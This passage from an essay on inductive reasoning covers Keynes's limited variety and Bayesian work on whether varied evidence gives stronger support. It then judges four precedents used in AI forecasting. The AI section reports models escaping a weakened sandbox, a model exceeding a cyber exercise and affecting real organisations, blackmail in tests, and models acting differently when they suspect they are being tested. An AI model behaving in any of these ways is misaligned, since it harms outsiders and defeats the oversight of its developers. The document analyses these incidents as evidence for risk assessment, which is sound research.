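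Russell also argues that one can always invent a property that all the examined things share and the next one lacks. This argument, which resembles the problem of the colour grue, is harder to answer. Limited variety can exclude such properties only if people can tell which properties arise from the generators, and Keynes gives no test for that.

Russell replaced Keynes's one postulate with five, including that things tend to persist and that there are separate chains of causes. He did not claim to prove them. He thought people believe them because animals that expected such things survived, which explains the belief but leaves Keynes's question about justification unanswered.

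### Later defences

No later defence of Keynes's assumption has won general support. Peden (2021), in *Probability and arguments*, examines five philosophers who adopted Keynes's view of probability as a relation between evidence and conclusion, and finds that none clearly improved on his treatment of initial probabilities. According to Peden, the problem is that such a theory turns mere facts about what is logically possible into strong beliefs about the world. For example, someone who gives each of ten independent possibilities an even chance must be 99.9% sure that at least one is true.

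One of the five, Frederick Benenson, does without initial probabilities by making the probability of a conclusion equal to the frequency in the observed sample. If the sample were a single drug that bent the tail and relieved pain, the next tail-bending drug would have a 100% probability of relieving pain. Benenson avoids this absurd result by saying that only large samples should guide belief, but he never says how large. Peden objects that small samples are still evidence, though weak, and that Keynes could allow for this by saying only that the probability is above zero.

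The idea behind limited variety has held up better than Keynes's justification of it. In *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993), Hilary Kornblith argued that induction works because the world contains natural kinds, whose properties occur together, and because human minds are suited to detecting them. He does not require people to know this before they generalise. This may satisfy philosophers who think a reliable method needs no prior guarantee, but it does not answer Keynes, who wanted a reason people could have in advance.

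## When varied evidence supports a conclusion more strongly

Keynes thought that a new instance supports a generalisation only by differing from the earlier ones. Philosophers now discuss the broader *variety-of-evidence thesis* that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence. Most of these philosophers are Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and use conditional probability to revise them. They have two main explanations of why the thesis should be true, but have also found cases where it is false.

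### Ruling out rivals

In 1982 the philosopher Paul Horwich proposed that varied evidence is better because it excludes more of the competing hypotheses. Suppose Hume is considering three hypotheses about eggs that look alike:

- They all taste good.
- They taste good if kept cool and bad if kept warm.
- Each has an even chance of tasting good, however he keeps it.

A person tastes two eggs and likes both. Either both came from a cool larder, or one came from the larder and the other from a warm shelf.

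| Hypothesis | Before | Two good cool eggs | One good cool egg, one good warm egg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All taste good | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| Only cool ones taste good | 40% | 57% | 0% |
| Even chance | 40% | 14% | 33% |

The first two hypotheses both imply that two cool eggs will taste good, so the uniform pair can't distinguish between them. A warm egg that tastes good rules out the second hypothesis.

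The eggs must differ in a way that affects what a rival hypothesis predicts. If Hume had bought one cool egg on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the first hypothesis would still have ended at 29%, because none of the three hypotheses' predictions depends on the day.

Horwich goes further and defines varied evidence as evidence that the rival hypotheses make unlikely. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, object that this departs from the ordinary meaning of "varied". A tick bite and a characteristic rash point to Lyme disease much more clearly than vomiting and fever do, but not because they are a more diverse pair. On Horwich's definition, even a single observation could be more varied than another.

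If variety instead means something like the spread of the measurements, the thesis can fail. Landes (2020), in *Variety of evidence and the elimination of hypotheses*, constructs counterexamples, one of which still works when reduced from four hypotheses to two. In it, a quantity lies between 0 and 3. Values near 0 are the most likely under the first hypothesis and very unlikely under the second, which favours the middle of the range. One set of measurements places the quantity between 0 and 0.1, and a more spread-out set places it between about 0.86 and 1. Each result has a probability of 6.6% under the first hypothesis. Under the second, the narrow result has a probability of only 0.3%, but the wider one has a probability of 6.1%. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the narrow result raises the probability of the first to 95%, while the wider one raises it only to 52%.

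### Results that predict one another

The second explanation starts from how well one result predicts the next. Wayne (1995), in *Bayesianism and Diverse Evidence*, illustrates it with someone who measures the acceleration due to gravity on Monday and repeats the experiment a week later. The first result makes the same result likely the second time, so getting it adds little. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and results E₁ and E₂:

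P(H | E₁, E₂) = P(H | E₁) × P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

When H guarantees the second result, P(E₂ | H, E₁) is 1, and the formula becomes Keynes's rule for repeated instances. One good cool egg raises the probability of the first hypothesis about eggs from 20% to 25%. A second cool egg then has an 87.5% chance of tasting good, but a warm egg has only 37.5%. Dividing 25% by these figures gives the 29% and 67% in the table. The two explanations agree here because the rival hypothesis is the reason a good warm egg is so surprising.

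The warm egg is also the riskier test, because it has a 62.5% chance of tasting bad, which would refute the first hypothesis. Hume therefore gains nothing just by deciding to vary his trials; he has to see how they turn out.

Wayne argued that Bayesian accounts of diverse evidence are at best incomplete. Myrvold (1996) replied that the second explanation is indeed incomplete, because it ignores how the relevant kind of diversity depends on the hypothesis, and showed how to fill the gap. For example, two symptoms may predict each other only because one disease causes both. That connection is no reason to discount the second symptom as evidence of the disease.

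Another objection is similar to the difficulty of counting resemblances. According to *Does Evidential Variety Depend on How the Evidence Is Described?*, Bayesian measures of this kind can rank the same two bodies of evidence differently when we split them into different parts. This is a serious problem for measuring variety, but it doesn't affect the calculation about the eggs, because the final probability of the first hypothesis depends only on how likely each whole pair was (70% for the uniform pair and 30% for the varied one).

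### One instrument or two

So far Hume has known for certain how each egg tasted. Bovens and Hartmann ask what happens when the reports themselves may be wrong. Their model makes these assumptions:

1. A hypothesis makes some testable consequence more likely, without necessarily guaranteeing it.
2. An instrument reports whether the consequence holds. It has a probability *r* of being reliable, and a reliable instrument is always right.
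3. An unreliable instrument gives a positive report with probability *a*, whatever the facts are, and does so afresh each time.
4. When there are two instruments, whether one is reliable has no bearing on whether the other is.

Their figures are easier to follow as a medical case. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. A protein is present in 90% of people who have the disease and in 10% of those who don't. A testing kit has a 20% chance of working, and a broken kit gives a positive result one time in five. A doctor can get two positive results by using one kit twice or two kits once each.

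| | One kit, used twice | Two kits, used once each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one kit works | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that the patient has the disease | 80% | 77% |

Two positives from one kit give stronger support than one positive from each of two kits. A broken kit gives two positives only one time in 25, while a working kit that has given one positive will always give another, so the second positive is good evidence that the kit works. The doctor's confidence that it works rises from 20% to 38% after the first positive and to 76% after the second. A second positive from a different kit is much weaker evidence that the first kit works.

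The case also shows that the second explanation is incomplete. The support from a second positive depends on the factor by which having the disease raises the chance of that result. After one positive, the same kit has a 51% chance of giving another, or 62% if the patient has the disease. For a new kit, the chances are 30% and 35%. Having the disease raises the chance by a larger factor for the same kit, so its second positive gives more support. The second explanation implies the opposite, because the same kit's results predict each other better.

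Bovens and Hartmann prove that one instrument beats two exactly when

(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) > 1/2

The instrument must therefore be unlikely to work, and unlikely to give a positive result if it doesn't. If the kits had a 50% chance of working, the left side would be 0.4 and two kits would be better. If the doctor knew that the kits worked, the left side would be zero, so this counterexample does not affect Keynes's examples, where we take the observations for granted.

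### Instruments that always err the same way

Claveau (2013) objects in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that scientists seldom worry about instruments that give random results. If an economist's figure is misleading because the data omit a common cause, repeating the calculation will give the same figure.

Claveau's main example is the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Other physicists suspected an unknown bias in the equipment, so the same result from an identical experiment would hardly have impressed them. On Bovens and Hartmann's assumptions, a repeated result should have made them trust the equipment more.

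Claveau therefore replaces the third assumption with one on which an unreliable source has a fixed bias and always gives the same answer. In the medical case, a broken kit has a 20% chance of always giving a positive result and an 80% chance of always giving a negative one. The doctor learns nothing from using the same kit again, so the probability of disease stays at 65%, where the first positive left it. Positive results from two different kits still raise it to 77%. On these assumptions, two fully independent sources always support the conclusion more strongly than one source used twice.

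Real instruments often fall between these extremes. Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, model reliable instruments that make random errors and biased ones that don't always give the same answer. With these instruments, repeated agreement can be evidence of bias. Suppose a good kit detects the protein 90% of the time when it is present, and a biased kit gives a positive 99% of the time whether or not the protein is there. Even if the protein is present, the good kit has only a 12% chance of giving twenty positives in a row, compared with 82% for the biased one, so such a run is a reason to distrust the kit.

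Claveau also considers sources that are partly independent, such as two teams with different equipment but the same training. Making such sources slightly more independent can reduce their support for a conclusion, though only when each source is at least 82% likely to be unreliable. This result is in some doubt because Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, finds two kinds of inconsistency in Claveau's measure of partial independence.

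### Testing a different consequence

Another way to vary the evidence is to test a different consequence of the hypothesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier still allow for biased sources and show that evidence varied in this way can support the hypothesis less than less varied evidence would, even when a source is fairly trustworthy.

One of their examples can be recast as a medical case. A laboratory has a 75% chance of being reliable and, if it isn't, a 33% chance of being biased towards positive results. A patient has a 50% chance of having a disease. Each of two signs appears in a third of people with the disease and 1% of people without it. A positive report on the first sign raises the probability of disease to 79%. A second positive report on the same sign leaves it at 79%, but a positive report on the other sign instead lowers it to 67%.

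The fall occurs, even though both signs point to the disease, because the reports also suggest that the laboratory is biased towards positive results. A laboratory with that bias would report both signs every time, whereas even a patient with the disease has only about a one in nine chance of having both. The probability of bias rises from 8% at the start to 39% after the first report and 67% after the second.

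Varied evidence can give weaker support even when it comes from independent laboratories. In another of Claveau and Grenier's examples, the probability of disease rises to 85% if two independent laboratories find the same sign, but only to 79% if they find different signs. Each sign occurs in a quarter of patients, so the disease gives little reason to expect both.

Suppose the sources of evidence are either fully shared or fully independent. Testing a second consequence can then support a hypothesis less than retesting the first, but only if the consequence is more reliably absent when the hypothesis is false than present when it is true. Many medical tests meet this condition, but Keynes's generalisations do not, because if "all eggs that look like this taste good" is true, every such egg is certain to taste good.

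Claveau and Grenier find further exceptions when independence is partial, and conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". Landes's criticism may affect these exceptions because they rely on Claveau's approach to measuring partial independence. The medical examples do not depend on that approach.

### Which differences help

Part of Keynes's claim survives. Varying an unessential resemblance, a feature that the instances share but the generalisation leaves out, helps when a rival explanation depends on that feature. If only cool eggs taste good, every good egg must have come from somewhere cool, so a good egg from a warm shelf refutes that hypothesis. A single biased kit can explain both positives only if both came from that kit, so using a second kit rules out this explanation. If the second test looks for another sign but is done in the same laboratory, the laboratory's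 bias could still explain both reports.

Even then, the hypothesis must give us reason to expect the new result. A surprising result gives the hypothesis little support if it would be nearly as surprising under that hypothesis as under its rivals.

Keynes's claim that the number of instances adds no support of its own is harder to defend, for the same reason as in the case of the coin that may have two heads. If the rival explanation is that a kit gives random results, the doctor can test that explanation just by using the same kit again, because a random kit will probably give conflicting results before long.

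How much a second neutrino measurement helps depends on which rival explanation it is meant to test. The ICARUS experiment timed neutrinos from the same beam as OPERA, at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, but used a different detector. It could therefore help to test what became the official explanation, a fault in OPERA's detector. It was less useful for testing whether the beam was at fault, because such a fault could have affected both experiments.

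## How AI precedents fare under these criteria

People who argue about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on precedents because nobody can yet observe the systems they most want to know about. In *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas (2023) collected 55 analogies for AI and discussed the risks of basing law and policy on them without reflection. Four common kinds of precedent are earlier AI models, natural selection, nuclear weapons, and the older technologies of steam, electricity and computing.

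The classical authors suggest the same questions for all four precedents. Following Aristotle, we can ask what general statement connects the source with AI. Hume and Mill would have us ask which resemblances and differences matter, and how much is still unknown. Keynes adds questions about how varied the instances are, what they all share that the target may lack, and how much the conclusion asserts.

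The ratings in the table are this reference's own judgments based on these questions, and a reader who gives the differences more or less weight could defend other ratings. "Strong" means the precedent alone is a good reason to expect the conclusion. "Moderate" means the precedent makes the conclusion noticeably more probable but needs support from other evidence. "Weak" means the precedent is at most a reason to investigate.

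| Precedent | Narrow conclusion | Broad conclusion | Fact that would change a rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier AI models | A slightly more capable model will have much the same virtues and faults: moderate | A far more capable model will have no dangerous hidden goals: weak | Whether such a model could hide its goals from testers |
| Natural selection | Training can produce aims that nobody intended: moderate | A superhuman AI would have aims fatal to humanity: weak | Whether good behaviour lasts as trained systems gain new options |
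| Nuclear weapons | Controlling scarce equipment can slow the spread of advanced AI: moderate | Threats of sabotage will stop rival powers from racing to build superhuman AI: weak | Whether the equipment stays scarce, and whether rivals can see each other's progress |
| Steam, electricity, computing | Most organisations will take years to reorganise around AI: strong | AI will change all work, AI research included, only over decades: weak | Whether productivity jumps in fields unlike software |

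### Earlier AI models

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well. They don't write its behaviour line by line, so they have to test for *misalignment*, a tendency to act against their intentions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues partly from each model to the next. The argument in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which concerns a model called Claude Mythos Preview, goes roughly like this:

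1. Earlier Claude models were not capable enough to hide dangerous goals reliably while huge numbers of people used them.
2. If they had consistently pursued such goals, people would have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw any, so those models probably had no such goals.
4. Mythos Preview came from a similar process.
5. So it probably has none either.

The general statement is that Anthropic's way of making models tends to produce ones without dangerous, consistent goals. Anthropic applies it only to models broadly similar to the earlier ones, which makes the argument a good example of Mill's adjacent case. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report set conditions for when its findings about Claude Opus 4 would cover a later model. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its "continuity argument" less weight because the gain in capability from the previous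 model to Mythos Preview was larger than in earlier releases.

Limited capability is an unessential resemblance of the kind Keynes wanted to eliminate, because all the earlier models share it and the next one may not. It is also the reason for believing line 2. Suppose a model has a 10% initial chance of having dangerous hidden goals, and a model without them never produces a warning sign. A clean record lowers the probability to about 1% if testers would catch such goals nine times in ten, but only to about 9% if a more capable model could hide them nine times in ten.

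METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, reviewed Anthropic's next assessment in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from the company's July models was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and they put less trust in the safeguards or the alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's report, so it doesn't add independent observations. But if they are right that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, the July case is weak evidence about a model without those limits.

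The limits of AI models are receding, and testers are finding them harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) could not use its hardest tasks to set an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, though the advance looked roughly on trend. METR's November evaluation (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1, another recent model, on tasks whose results can be checked. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model because the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which METR reviewed, lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its argument.

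For ordinary faults, we can check how well one model predicts another. Anthropic put several Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and counted how often each used files or login credentials from outside it. The rates come from the coverage by Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*:

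- Mythos 5: 39%
- Opus 5.5: 3.3%
- Mythos 5.2: 3.1%

Predicting Mythos 5.2's rate from Opus 5.5's would have been almost exactly right, while predicting it from Mythos 5's, perhaps because of the shared name, would have been wrong by a factor of more than twelve. The rate improved from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, but the size of the change shows that rates can change greatly between one company's models within a few months, so the narrow conclusion gets only "moderate".

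The low rates may also be a poor guide to behaviour outside tests. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models did that it suspected it was being tested. METR (2026) had raised this problem in March about an earlier model, Opus 4.6. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, every test result shares a feature that real use lacks, and more tests of the same sort don't remove it.

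A possible contrary case comes from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. This refutes any claim that models trained this way stay within their task, but not the claim about hidden goals, since a model can break rules simply to finish the job. There had been some warning of this fault, since Anthropic reported in April that two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, sometimes took worrying actions to get around obstacles.

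What to expect next depends partly on the cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint about a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, attributing incidents of Claude hacking outsiders to misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation in the institute's test. All 43 runs probably had the same settings, and if so, by Hume's sixth rule we should look for something else that differed in the nine.

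Even if we correctly inferred how well aligned the next model is, we would still not know how dangerous it is. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, but also its riskiest because it could do more and people gave it more independence. Good behaviour in earlier models is therefore weaker evidence that the next model will be low-risk than that it will behave well.

The most useful new evidence would show whether capable models can hide their goals. Researchers could train models to have known bad goals and see whether testers can pick out those models without being told which they are. Anthropic has trained misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or consistent misalignment. But it used versions of Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model than Mythos Preview, and says this significantly limits its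 confidence that the finding applies to Mythos Preview.

### Natural selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use a much more distant precedent. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and a taste for sweet food helped because sweet food was a good source of energy. People now like sweetness for its own sake and drink sweeteners with no calories. They also use contraception, which reduces the number of descendants they leave. Yudkowsky and Soares think training an AI will likewise produce aims its developers did not choose and could not have predicted.

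The general statement could be that a process that selects for one result *can* produce minds that want something else. One clear case is enough to establish that. The book's conclusion requires much more: that the aims of a superhuman AI would differ from ours, that pursuing them would be fatal to us, and that we could not stop it. Suppose someone gives the first of these three claims a probability of 90%, and each of the other two 50% if the earlier ones are true. The conclusion then has a probability of 22.5%. Human evolution bears mainly on the first of the three.

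People also disagree about what happened in the source case. *Evolution Solved Alignment*, a 2023 essay by Jacob Cannell, argued that humans are a great success by evolution's standard because there are billions of us, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares look at what people want. Both descriptions are accurate, so the precedent supports pessimism or optimism depending on which property we carry over to AI.

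Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes a related argument about abilities. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden leap in what an AI can do. Those who expect it point out that human abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope attributes this growth to culture. Individuals had always learned far more in a lifetime than their genes could record, but nearly all of it was lost when they died. Once culture let people pass on what they had learned, knowledge accumulated. AI training already preserves what a system learns, so developers have no similar gain left to make.

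Pope judges a precedent by whether the same causes operate in both cases. He imagines a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its accidents would be no reason to fear other companies' cars. He argues that developers would have to do three things to repeat what happened to humans: build a second learning process inside the AI, give it billions of times more optimising power than the training outside, and let it run unsupervised.

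Zvi Mowshowitz answers in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would exclude almost every historical precedent, because we can usually find some mechanism that doesn't carry over exactly. He adds that if a company whose cars had landmines for hubcaps had come to dominate the market, that would be worth knowing when thinking about car companies in general.

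Pope's method is the stronger one in this exchange. Aristotle made the same demand when he asked what sweat and the sea had in common besides salt. But Pope's explanation of evolution is less secure. Many animals pass information to their young by imitation, by teaching, or by changing their surroundings, as beavers do with dams, so culture may have widened an existing channel rather than opened a new one. Developers have also begun training models to reason at length before answering, which brings AI a little closer to having a learning process within a learning process, though nowhere near a billionfold imbalance.

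Explaining why human abilities grew quickly doesn't show that training gives an AI the right aims. Two other differences between evolution and training matter more for that question. The first is that natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that then learns for itself, whereas training adjusts the working network directly. The second, which William MacAskill raised in a 2025 review of the book, is that AI developers try to make good behaviour carry over to new situations, whereas nobody was trying to make evolved creatures go on maximising their offspring in unfamiliar surroundings. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that developers can correct only the faults they notice.

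Natural selection has produced millions of species, but only one that could invent contraception, so we have a single example of what intelligent creatures do with new options. Examples from deliberate breeding would add some variety. From 1959, Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues in Siberia bred silver foxes, choosing the tamest in each generation, and after some decades the foxes sought out human company. The breeders got roughly what they selected for. But no fox could outwit them, so the foxes are as poor a guide to superhuman AI as early humans are.

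There is now more direct evidence on the narrow conclusion, and Reid's rule is to prefer it. The nine runs in the British test are examples of behaviour nobody asked for. In its April report, Anthropic attributes an earlier fault, Claude models' use of blackmail in some tests, to the initial phase of training on large amounts of text. It also accepts that rewarding a model for long-term planning could in theory teach it to seek power even if every rewarded outcome was harmless. That possibility is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, but Anthropic reached it by thinking about how training works.

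To test the broad conclusion, researchers could train systems in a restricted setting, give them options they had never had, and see whether they still behave well. If the systems regularly stopped behaving well, and more capable ones did so more often, the human precedent would look much more relevant. If they kept behaving well across many training methods, humans would look like the exception. The "weak" rating in the table applies only to the argument from evolution, and Yudkowsky and Soares have other arguments.

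### Nuclear weapons

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, draw on nuclear history for two policies. They want governments to track advanced AI chips much as they track uranium and plutonium, to keep the chips from terrorists and hostile states. They also think the great powers can deter one another from racing to build *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that saw a rival about to gain dominance through superintelligence would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing the rival's data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction.

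The proposal about chips depends on the claim that governments can slow the spread of a dangerous technology by controlling a scarce input. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. Control of materials was only one reason the number stayed low, since some countries relied on American protection and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built.

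AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respect that matters most here, since training the largest models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips that only a few companies can make. But a finished model is a computer file, so a thief could copy it without limit, whereas stolen plutonium yields a fixed number of bombs. Chips also have a vast civilian market, which makes them harder to track. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) object to policies of this kind partly because the cost of training a model of any given ability keeps falling. That is a good reason to expect chip controls to delay the spread of AI rather than prevent it. If developers learned to train leading models on ordinary computers, there would no longer be a case for expecting even a delay.

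The inference from nuclear deterrence is much less certain. Nuclear deterrence relies on the general statement that a state won't start an attack that would bring about its own destruction. In Aristotle's scheme the target case has to fall under that statement, and the AI case doesn't, because training an AI is not an attack and losing a data centre would not destroy a state. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation raised similar objections in a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in the same year that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work, partly because a state could not easily tell how close its rival was or be sure that sabotage would stop it. A missile launch is easier to detect. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The claim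 in that title is comparative, so it could be true even if such deterrence were unreliable.

A better source would be sabotage of nuclear *programmes*. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009. These cases at least match the proposed action, which is to stop a rival before it succeeds. They also vary in method and place. But none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons, while the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have them. An attacker would have to worry about retaliation on a scale that Israel never faced from Iraq. The targets' lack of nuclear weapons is the kind of shared circumstance a critic should look for, because it plausibly explains why the attackers dared to act.

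There are contrary cases too. American officials considered action against China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid on Iraq forced the country onto a slower technical path but also set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. A plan for deterrence therefore has to take into account that even a successful strike can make the victim more determined.

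The rating would rise if states found a reliable way to see what a rival's data centres were doing, and if there were good evidence that sabotage could delay a project by years rather than weeks. Both conditions concern AI projects, not nuclear weapons. The nuclear history is still useful as a guide-post in Mill's sense, because planners can learn from it to investigate visibility, delay and retaliation.

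### Steam, electricity and computing

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument from historical precedent in *AI as Normal Technology* is that powerful technologies change the economy slowly, because people must first turn inventions into products, learn to use them, and reorganise their work.

Electricity is their best-known example. Thomas Edison opened a generating station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came only when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

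Steam and computing both took decades to raise productivity growth substantially. Nicholas Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated that steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth after 1850, about eighty years after James Watt's patent. The first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, but American productivity growth did not pick up sharply until about 1995.

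This is the best-supported of the four precedents by Keynes's standard. Its three instances come from different centuries and differ in what the technology did and who used it. We also know a good deal about the cause, and it plainly still operates today, since a hospital or a bank can't redesign its procedures quickly. The narrow conclusion that most organisations will take years to reorganise around AI is therefore rated "strong".

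The precedents give weaker support for "decades." The three delays were roughly eighty, forty and twenty-five years, depending on the starting dates, so they suggest that delays are shrinking as much as that they are long. The older technologies also shared two circumstances that AI at least partly lacks. Factories had to buy and install steam engines, motors and early computers, while AI reaches people through devices and networks they already have. More importantly, none of the older technologies could help with its own adoption, whereas an AI system can already write the software that a business needs in order to use it.

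Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project emphasized both kinds of difference in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They noted that professionals had readily taken up chatbots, even in regulated fields such as medicine, and they expect AI to speed up AI research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly anticipated these arguments. They distinguish trying a tool from relying on it, and they think the slow steps are learning from real-world experience and meeting safety requirements, which extra intelligence does little to speed up.

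Evidence from 2026 favours the critics in one field. According to Calvin's list, which Mowshowitz reprints, Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not dispute the figure and regarded it as ordinary business. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. But METR thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

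Other software organisations have also moved quickly. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used successive Claude models during the year to find security flaws. One of its engineers told Pogorelec's readers that Mythos 5.2 had found roughly twice as many as its predecessor.

These cases refute the claim that every field must wait decades. They are much weaker evidence about the economy as a whole, because they are so similar. In all of them, the users are programmers, the work is already on a computer, a machine can check many of the results within minutes, and nobody needs a licence or a building permit. A nurse's or builder's work differs in each of these respects, any of which could explain the speed in these cases.

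Another software company reporting rapid progress would therefore add little evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. A large, sustained rise in productivity in hospitals or construction would be much better evidence, because their explanation predicts the longest delays there. But if AI did most software work for several years and productivity elsewhere barely moved, the electric factory would look like a good precedent for AI.
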